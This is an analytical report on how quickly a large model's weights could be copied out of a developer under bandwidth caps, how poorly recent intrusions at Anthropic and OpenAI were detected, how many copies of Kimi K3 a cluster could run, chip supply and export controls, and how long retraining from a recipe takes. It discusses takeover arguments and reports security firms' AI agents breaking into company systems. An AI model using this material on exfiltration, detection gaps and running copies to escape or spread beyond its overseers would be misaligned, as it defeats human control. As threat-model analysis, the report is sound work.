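| Rate | K3 as released, 1.56 TB | At 1.15 bits per weight, 0.4 TB | At 0.1 bits per weight, 35 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 21 minutes | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
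| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 54 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cap of 1 TB a day | 1.6 days | 10 hours | 50 minutes |
| Cap of 100 GB a day | 16 days | 4 days | 8 hours |

With the compression Brown and colleagues demonstrated on a small model, the tighter cap still gives the developer several days to react. If the 0.1-bit figure held for a model like K3, the developer would have only about eight hours.

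### Known intrusions at leading developers

Several people gained unauthorised access to systems at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but none is known to have reached the weights. In October, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. The agents found a way in within 12 hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but Anthropic said they did not access source code or weights.

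Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications of its findings. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and so benefits from an alarming report. But Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

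In July, researchers from another start-up, Hacktron, got into OpenAI's private code repository. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of their report, and the researchers said they had downloaded no code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. A limit on outgoing data would have done little to protect that code, because it is far smaller than a model's weights.

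In April, contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The incident involved using a model in place, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the company learned about it from an outside tip, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, and by then Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks.

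That is almost as long as the 16 days that a 100 GB cap would give a developer to notice the removal of K3's weights. The comparison is imperfect because the contractors never reached the servers that hold the weights, where monitoring is presumably stricter. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. Still, outsiders told the developer about all three intrusions, and a thief who wanted to keep the weights would have no reason to report the theft.

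## What hardware does another copy need, and how long does it take to get?

The weights must be loaded into accelerators at the new site before the copy can run. Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight large-memory chips, although Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for serving it efficiently. A company with a big cluster can therefore start thousands of copies almost at once. New chips ordered in late 2026 will probably take three to nine months to arrive, and building new factories for the scarcest parts takes years.

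### One copy of K3 on eight chips

On the day Moonshot AI released K3's weights, AMD (2026) published instructions for running the model on eight of its MI355X accelerators. Each accelerator has 288 GiB of memory (a GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.07 GB), and the weights take up 191 GiB of it. A conversation that filled K3's limit of about a million tokens would take up another 14 GiB, leaving roughly 83 GiB for the serving software's working space and other conversations.

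The eight chips together hold 1.64 TB of weights, slightly more than the 1.56 TB file, because each chip gets a full copy of some smaller blocks.

Such a long conversation needs so little memory because only 24 of K3's 93 layers store something for every earlier token. Each of the 24 stores 576 numbers per token, at one byte per number:

24 × 576 bytes ≈ 13.8 kilobytes per token

A million tokens take up about 14.5 GB on each chip, and temporary data adds another gigabyte. The other 69 layers store a running summary that stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

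AMD calculated the million-token figure. Its test, which used 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, limited conversations to about 16,000 tokens. The test showed that the copy worked, but AMD published no speed figures.

All of K3's experts have to stay in the accelerators' memory, although each token uses only 16 of the 896 in a layer, because the software can't know in advance which ones the router will pick. The experts that a single token uses contain about 26 GB of weights:

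1,446 GB × 16 ÷ 896 ≈ 26 GB

Together, the eight chips can read 64 TB per second from their own memory, so reading 26 GB takes about 0.4 milliseconds. A disk that delivers 13 GB per second, like the ones in Zhu and colleagues' servers, would take two seconds. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 17 minutes. A copy of K3 could run this way on far fewer accelerators, but it would be too slow for most purposes.

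Serving several users at once makes the problem worse, because the router sends their tokens to different experts. If it chose all experts equally often, 64 simultaneous conversations would use about two-thirds of the experts in each layer for every round of new tokens.

### Why Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more

Moonshot AI recommends "supernode" systems of at least 64 accelerators because K3 runs more efficiently on a larger group of chips with very fast links between them. The reason lies in how the work divides among the experts. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory once per round, whether the expert then processes one token or a hundred. Each token uses one expert in 56, so with 64 conversations the average expert gets:

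64 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.1 tokens per round

The chips then spend most of their time reading weights and very little calculating. With 4,000 conversations, the average expert would get about 70 tokens each time its weights are read, and the chips would get far more done.

A larger group of chips has room for that many conversations. If an operator runs eight separate copies on 64 MI355X chips, the chips store the weights eight times and have less than 7 TB left for everything else. A single copy spread over all 64 chips leaves up to 18 TB, or somewhat less if the operator duplicates some of the busiest weights.

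The links have to be fast because each chip would hold only some of the experts, for example 14 of the 896 in each layer. In almost every layer, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its 16 experts, and the results have to return. On slow links, the chips would spend much of their time waiting.

### How many copies fit on 100,000 chips?

The number of copies a cluster can run depends mainly on how many chips the operator gives to each. With 100,000 MI355X chips, the results are:

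| | 8 chips per instance | 64 chips per instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12,500 | About 1,560 |
| Power per instance | About 16 kW | About 126 kW |
| Memory left for conversations, per 64 chips | Under 7 TB | Up to 18 TB |

The power figures assume that each chip, with its share of the server, draws about as much power as in NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which holds 72 accelerators. That rack draws at most 142 kW, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*.

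The 1,560 larger instances could probably serve more users in total than the 12,500 smaller ones, because they use the same chips more efficiently. The smaller instances would suit an owner who wanted many separate copies, for example so that a fault in one didn't affect the others.

Each instance can hold many conversations at once. After loading the weights, each chip in AMD's set-up has about 103 GB of memory left, which is enough for seven conversations of a million tokens or about 365 of 16,000 tokens. The actual numbers would be lower because the serving software needs some of that memory. AMD set a limit of 64 conversations, and at 64 each, the 12,500 instances would hold 800,000 conversations at once.

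For AI agents that work alone on long tasks, it can make sense to count each of these conversations as a copy. But all 64 agents on an instance depend on one group of chips in a single server and would all stop if that server failed.

### Can whoever trains a model run a vast number of copies?

A common argument is that the first company to train a very capable AI will immediately be able to run an enormous number of copies. Forethought, a research organisation, makes this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Forethought estimated that enough computing power to train a leading model in 2025 could run "probably hundreds of thousands of copies", each producing about ten words per second. It expected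 the number to reach many millions within a few years.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses the same reasoning to argue that if an AI would be smart enough to take over the world with a million instances, that many will probably be running soon.

K3's figures broadly support the estimate if "copies" means parallel streams of work. Memory on 100,000 chips allows for 800,000 streams at AMD's setting. Speed is harder to judge, but the rate at which the chips read their memory sets an upper limit. An MI355X reads 8 TB per second, so it needs about 26 milliseconds to read its 205 GB of weights. If a round of tokens uses all the weights, an instance can complete at most 39 rounds per second, and each conversation gets one token per round. Forethought's speed of ten words per second is about 13 tokens per second, so the hardware could reach it while running well below the limit.

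Larger groups of chips may do much better. In December 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax released a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, almost as large as K3. 鉅亨網's *#GB300 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page, lists its speed on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as 1,589 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips could run about 12 million streams at ten words per second each. Long conversations would lower the number. K3 would probably run fewer streams too, because it uses more than 100 billion parameters per token, compared with 66 billion for MiniMax's model.

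If a copy means a separately loaded set of weights, a million copies of K3 would take at least 8 million chips. That is four times the two million NVIDIA chips that Amazon plans to add to its data centres in 2027 and 2028.

Forethought also points out that the first AI systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, although Forethought expects efficiency improvements to close the gap soon afterwards.

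### Power and competing demand

A cluster of 100,000 chips draws nearly 200 megawatts (142 kW for every 72 chips), before counting the building's cooling system. A developer that has just finished training on such a cluster already has this power, so power limits growth beyond the cluster but not the first wave of copies.

According to IBTimes UK, Business Insider reported in October 2026 that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks ahead of installation, followed by $3 billion a month. Amazon was storing some equipment in warehouses because certain data centres lacked the power to run it. An Amazon spokesperson said keeping finished hardware near its installation site was "best business practice". The report doesn't establish how many racks were in storage for lack of power and how many were there as part of the normal installation schedule.

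The more immediate limit is that the developer has other uses for the chips, which may include serving paying customers or training the next model. A developer that rents its training cluster may also lose the chips when the contract ends.

A developer with enough computing power to train a model may not have enough to meet demand for it. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2 in 2025, users complained within days that it was slow, and the company admitted that it was, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. US export controls had left both companies short of chips, so their difficulties are weaker evidence about American developers with larger clusters.

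Mint suggests the shortage also helps explain why Chinese developers release their weights. When Moonshot AI publishes a model's weights, for example, companies with more chips can run the model for users Moonshot can't serve, but Moonshot gives up control over who makes copies.

Forethought's estimate is best read as the number of copies a developer could run if it put its other work aside, which it could do in an emergency or if the copies were valuable enough. How many it would actually run depends on how much its other customers and projects are worth.

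### Starting without any chips

A builder who has the weights but no accelerators can rent chips, buy them, or try to build the facilities that house or make them. The approximate times in late 2026 are:

| Way of getting hardware | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from a cloud provider | Almost none if chips are free | Other customers |
| Buy NVIDIA GB300 systems | 14–26 weeks | Supply of chips and parts |
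| Buy NVIDIA B300 chips | 26–40 weeks | Supply of chips and parts |
| Build a data centre | Roughly 1–2 years, sometimes longer | Construction and electricity |
| Build a chip factory | Several years | Construction, equipment and setting up production |

Renting is the quickest way to get hardware because the provider already has it. Eight chips are a small order. A group of 64 with fast links between them is harder to find, and thousands may require a contract well in advance.

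Rental prices suggest that demand was strong for most of 2026. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of the company's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the newer B300 cost over 60% more to rent than when it was introduced. Rental contract prices for the B300 and GB300 then fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by 鉅亨網. 鉅亨網 attributes the fall partly to new supply. One month of lower prices is not enough to tell whether renting will stay easier.

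Buying takes longer. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* reports waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which combines the accelerator with an ordinary processor. IT之家's *AI 芯片挤占消费级 GPU 产能，英伟达被曝缩减 RTX 50 系列显卡供货量* gives the same figures and attributes them to server manufacturers. Both articles rely on Taiwanese press reports that quote unnamed people in the supply chain, so neither independently confirms the other. NVIDIA's partners were still delivering earlier orders on schedule. Most customers who had ordered in the previous six months could expect their servers in the second or third quarter of 2027.

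A large buyer may also need somewhere to put the chips. A full GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and 142 kW of electricity, and many older data centres can supply neither. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build, or less than a year when people are really trying. Building a data centre is roughly comparable, but getting a new connection to the electricity grid can take longer than the construction. An owner who needs only one copy can avoid most of this, because eight chips draw about as much power as a few electric ovens.

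Chip factories take the longest to get. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory manufacturer, is building a $13 billion plant that should start operating only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. The company already has experienced staff and knows how to make memory chips, while a newcomer would also have to develop the manufacturing process. Building a factory therefore makes no sense as a way to get one more copy of an existing model, but it affects how fast the world's total number of copies can grow.

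### From silicon wafer to working server

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A factory builds the circuits on the wafer in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and removes or adds material according to the pattern. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that produce and focus this light, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most leading AI chips. An advanced wafer typically spends about three months or more in the factory.

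The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. This is a stack of memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical connections that let the processor read them very quickly. K3's weights are stored in this memory, so the supply of HBM largely determines how many copies the world's new chips can hold. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities: SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron.

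In a step called advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work too. Server makers then fit the packages onto circuit boards, add ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling, and test the result. For the largest systems, they also assemble the servers into racks before delivery.

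Any missing part delays the whole server. Memory was in especially short supply in late 2026, and a new buyer had to compete for what existing customers hadn't reserved. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Long-term contracts with ten large customers cover 60–70% of the company's capacity. Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that similar agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

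Factories can't easily make more HBM without making less of something else. The brokerage KB Securities estimates that HBM4 takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, according to Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. Samsung expects later generations to use larger chips and more layers, so each wafer will yield fewer chips. KB Securities also found that Samsung and SK Hynix had less than ten days of stock left in the third quarter.

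Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary by about two years. Samsung expects it to last into 2028. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply is unlikely to catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). SK Hynix says the shortage could last until 2030. These companies profit from high prices and from customers who fear running out, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Investors seem less convinced that demand will last. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because of doubts about future AI spending. The full order books are stronger evidence of a shortage than the forecasts, at least for 2027.

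Circuit boards also became scarce. Boards for AI servers have three to five times as many layers as conventional ones and need special glass fabric and laminates that weaken fast signals less. In April, a director at the chip company Broadcom said waiting times for boards had grown from six weeks to six months. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* also cites an unnamed supplier with some orders that would take 30 months, but notes that this is one company's figure, not an average. A German board maker said the wait for even a standard laminate had risen from a few days to about four weeks.

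A server can arrive sooner than these waits suggest because established manufacturers order boards and memory long before a customer orders the finished product. A GB300 system can arrive in 14 weeks even though its boards may have taken six months. Board makers also give AI servers priority over ordinary computers, so the shortage affects HP and Dell more than it affects a company buying accelerators. A newcomer that wanted to design and build its own servers would have no stock of parts and would face the full wait for each one.

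### US chip controls

For companies in China, export law can cause more delay than manufacturing. The United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China and, for years, usually refused it. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy for some older chips. Officials can decide case by case on chips that fall below limits on both calculating speed and memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify if the exporter meets certain conditions.

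The first limit uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 21,000. AMD gives the MI355X's speed as 10,100 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

10,100 × 4 ≈ 40,000

The MI355X therefore has almost twice the permitted TPP, and its memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second also exceeds the limit of 6.5. The MI325X qualifies and has 256 GB of memory, so eight of them could in principle hold K3's weights, at 205 GB per chip. The controls restrict the best hardware for running K3 more than other hardware that can run it.

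Chinese companies could also avoid the export rules by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to prevent this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described remote computing in third countries as a way around existing restrictions in its announcement (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several linked buildings.

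The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs a licence to start using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Separately, the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

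The threshold equals about 750 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. In MI355X chips, it is:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 300

A data centre could offer Chinese customers 300 MI355X chips without reaching the threshold, enough to run 37 copies of K3 at eight chips each, or four copies at 64 chips each. The rule would therefore do little to stop a Chinese company from running a few copies of an existing model abroad. It is a much greater obstacle to running thousands of copies or training a new model on a large cluster.

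Moonshot AI is particularly exposed because it rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers providers outside China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The article's source is one unnamed person with knowledge of the company's operations, who said computing capacity in China couldn't make up for the loss.

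This forecast is for the worst case, since the US government will consider licence applications individually and may approve some. But the effects began before any decision on existing services was due. Moonshot AI reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for NVIDIA chips in an Indonesian data centre, and NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries. Moonshot AI has been looking for more capacity in Europe, but the remote-access rule applies there too.

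The delay applies to new models. Anyone who already has K3's weights can still copy them in minutes, and companies outside China can still run them on whatever chips they have. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind flagship releases (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

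Chinese chips could reduce the effect. MiniMax's speed on the Ascend 950DT indicates that Huawei's hardware can run a model of K3's size well. Training is harder, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for it. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

The rule may even shorten the wait for other customers. It left data centres in Asia with more computing capacity than they could rent out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. An American or European company looking for chips could benefit, provided it isn't working on behalf of a Chinese one.

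Controls on physical shipments also have gaps. unwire.hk's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents listing a GB300 rack, by serial number, as installed in a Shanghai data centre. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that such racks, which are about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too large to smuggle. The documents don't show how the rack reached China or whether the exporter had a licence. One such rack has 72 accelerators joined by fast links, more than the 64 that Moonshot AI recommends for a copy of K3.

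## How long would it take to rebuild the system from its recipe?

A developer that has lost every copy of the weights but still has the training code, data and settings can train new ones. This would probably take two to seven months on a cluster like those that trained recent leading models. It would cost far less than developing the first system did, because the developer already knows what works. The rebuilt system would have about the same abilities as the first but would answer many individual questions differently.

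### The stages of a rebuild

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes every stage of training in unusual detail. The largest of the six models it covers has 375 billion weights, about an eighth as many as K3. Despite the name, the models are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

Rebuilding starts with the data. The K2-Horizon team collected web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and used other models to write about 10 trillion tokens of text. The finished pre-training data takes up 21.6 TB. A rebuilder who still had it could copy it over a 10-gigabit line in under five hours. A rebuilder who had only the programs that produced the data would have to run them again. At the speed reported for MiniMax's model on Huawei chips, 10,000 of those chips would need about a week to write 10 trillion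 tokens.

The largest K2-Horizon model learned to predict the next token from 15.1 trillion tokens of text during pre-training. The team then trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, which also taught it to handle much longer documents.

Post-training took 13.3 days. For 4.7 of those days, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions in parallel, for tasks such as searching the web and using tools. A program scored each version's attempts. The team merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and spent the other 8.6 days fine-tuning the merged model on example answers. These times exclude the gaps when the team prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips. A rebuilder could skip most of the experiments.

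The team tested the models throughout training, then checked the finished ones for safety. Much of a rebuilder's testing could likewise overlap with training.

### How long does pre-training take?

Pre-training uses most of the computing power. Its length follows from a simple formula:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful calculation. Chips lose most of the rest while waiting for data from memory or from one another.

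As an invented example, take a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40%:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The time depends heavily on utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on NVIDIA's H800, a chip of about this speed. At those rates, the example would take 165 to 386 days. At the 55% that ByteDance reached on 12,288 accelerators, it would take 105 days.

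K3 would need much less. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per active weight for each token of training text. Moonshot AI hasn't published how much text it used, but suppose it was 31 trillion tokens, twice the amount for Kimi K2:

6 × 104 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

With 10,000 of the same chips at 40% utilisation, this takes 56 days. With 100,000, the formula gives less than six days, but that is probably too optimistic.

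Adding chips eventually stops speeding up training because each step processes one batch of text and needs the weights from the previous step. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 450,000 pre-training steps of about 34 million tokens each, so even at one second per step, pre-training would have taken more than five days. If 100,000 chips shared a batch of that size, each would process only about 335 tokens per step, and utilisation would fall sharply.

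A rebuilder could use larger batches, but this would change the recipe and perhaps the result. In small tests by the K2-Horizon team, halving the batch size lowered the model's final training error by 3–5%. The gain on text outside the training data was smaller, and at one model size it disappeared.

### How long do real runs last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has collected the lengths of many training runs. These are some of the best-known large ones:

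| Model | Developer | Published | Operations | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 33 days |
| BLOOM-176B | BigScience | 2022 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
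| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

How long a rebuild takes depends at least as much on the cluster as on the model. Grok 3 needed about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4, but its training run was slightly shorter because xAI had a much more powerful cluster. BLOOM took almost eight times as long to train as GPT-3, though it needed only a fifth more operations.

Developers also have a reason to limit the length of training runs. A run that starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, developers do better to wait and start a shorter run. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

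A short calculation gives the same central figure. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts *L* years, and that the useful work a developer gets for its money grows at a rate *g* per year. An earlier start gives the run more time but ties it to older technology, so the total work is proportional to:

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. By Epoch AI's central estimates, better methods triple the useful work each year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.35. Together they multiply it by about 4.05, so *g* is ln(4.05) ≈ 1.4 and *L* is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

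Leading runs have grown about 40% longer each year since 2020. If this continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit matters less to a rebuilder, who wants to finish a fixed amount of work rather than train the best possible model. A rebuilder who keeps the old recipe gains only from better hardware. By the same kind of calculation, waiting for that hardware would save time only if the run would otherwise last more than 3.3 years (1 ÷ ln 1.35). For a shorter run, a rebuilder who already has a suitable cluster would finish sooner by starting at once.

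### Interruptions

The formula assumes the cluster never stops. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training run that lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 accelerators, but only 77% of that time went into steps that counted towards the final model. The cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. Faults, restarts and repeated steps account for most of the other 3.3 lost days, and a typical restart delayed the run by about an hour. After the team fixed some of the problems, the productive share rose to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps.

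In the invented example, 145 days of useful work would take 188 days if 77% of the time were useful, and 157 days if 92.3% were. With two weeks of post-training, as for K2-Horizon, the rebuild would take roughly six months before final testing.

Larger clusters fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Training was still productive more than 90% of the time because software handled most of the recovery. Over three months, a system called ByteRobust detected more than 38,000 explicit failures and still kept training on 9,600 accelerators productive 97% of the time.

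Training can recover from a fault because the program regularly saves its complete state as a checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), this includes the weights, the seeds for the random number generators, and the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to adjust each weight. After a fault, the program reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the steps since then.

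Checkpoints could also shorten a rebuild. A developer who lost the final weights but found a checkpoint from halfway through pre-training would need to repeat only the second half. If the checkpoint was from just before post-training, the work might take two weeks.

### Why does the second build cost less?

Before training a model for release, a developer runs many smaller experiments, generates data, and trains models that it never releases. For the final runs alone, Denain and Wu estimate these shares of research computing costs:

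| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 – H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If these shares are typical, repeating the final runs would cost between a tenth and a quarter of the original research computing budget. Beyond that, someone with the complete recipe would pay for little except testing and the engineers' time.

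The K2-Horizon team spent some of its money searching for the right batch size. It compared two batch sizes on models of three widths, and tried nine learning rates (which set how far each step adjusts the weights) for each combination. A rebuilder needs only the batch size and learning rate that the team chose.

The estimates are rough because the companies don't publish what individual runs cost. For example, MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

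Denain and Wu also asked whether companies trailing the leaders spend less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The argument is stronger for a rebuilder, who has the settings and doesn't have to infer them from publications and rumours.

Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, the invented run would cost about $520 million to $1.04 billion, and training K3 for 56 days on 10,000 chips would cost $20–40 million. Both estimates leave out interruptions and post-training, and chip rental prices rose during most of 2026, so the real costs would probably be higher.

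### What does a written recipe leave out?

GPT-3 is an early example of a system that outsiders tried to rebuild from only a description. In 2020, OpenAI published the model's design and main settings, but not its weights, training code or full data. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed to reproduce it, released a model with 20 billion weights in February 2022, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta released OPT-175B three months later and judged it comparable to GPT-3. BLOOM, a multilingual model of the same size from a large international collaboration, followed in July.

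The two years between GPT-3 and its full-size successors don't measure how long a rebuild takes. Meta's training run lasted only 33 days. The teams also had to decide that the project was worth the money, find enough chips, write the code and collect the data. A developer with a complete recipe wouldn't have to write the code or collect the data.

Today's technical reports still leave gaps. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot AI had a language model rewrite high-quality text in different styles, so that the new model could learn more from the same facts. In one test, an early version of K2 scored 28.9 on factual questions after training once on ten rewritten versions, and 23.8 after training ten times on the original text. Moonshot AI released the weights but not the training text, so an outsider who followed the described method would end up with different text.

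Some projects publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models since 2024. The K2-Horizon team released the pre-training data, 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. MBZUAI (2026) said when it launched the models in September that researchers anywhere could inspect and reproduce them.

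Even so, running the K2-Horizon code from start to finish would not repeat everything that happened. The team changed the mix of data partway through pre-training and discarded the optimiser's state at that point. When the training error rose suddenly, which is called a loss spike, the team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it had to go back further.

In one of these cases, the error jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the spike returned after most restarts from the latest checkpoint. Going back about 3,500 steps fixed the problem for only a few hundred steps. Later, the software restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and the run got past the trouble only after going back another 500 steps. The team deliberately set no limit on these restarts. Repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back.

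The logs record these decisions, but a rebuilt model would probably spike at different points and need new ones. This wouldn't necessarily add much time, since the furthest the original run went back was 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the total.

Better methods can also remove the need for such decisions. Moonshot AI found that one type of spike began when certain values inside the model grew too large, so it added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever this happens. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. Anyone who has the code benefits from this rule, even if they don't understand it.

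### Does rebuilding depend on skills that nobody wrote down?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this question for nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that building a bomb depends on practical skills as well as on physics and blueprints. If the people with these skills retired without training successors, later builders would partly have to reinvent the weapon.

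Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and stored in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be.

Part of the evidence comes from the first atomic bomb project. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945, the Los Alamos laboratory he directed had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of whom worked on practical tasks such as casting explosives without bubbles.

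MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed almost fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but said they still needed judgement to know when to trust them. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook, but couldn't.

Attempts to copy the American atomic bomb took surprisingly long. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but it took five years and ended up with a different design.

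These times reflect more than missing skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. They add that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

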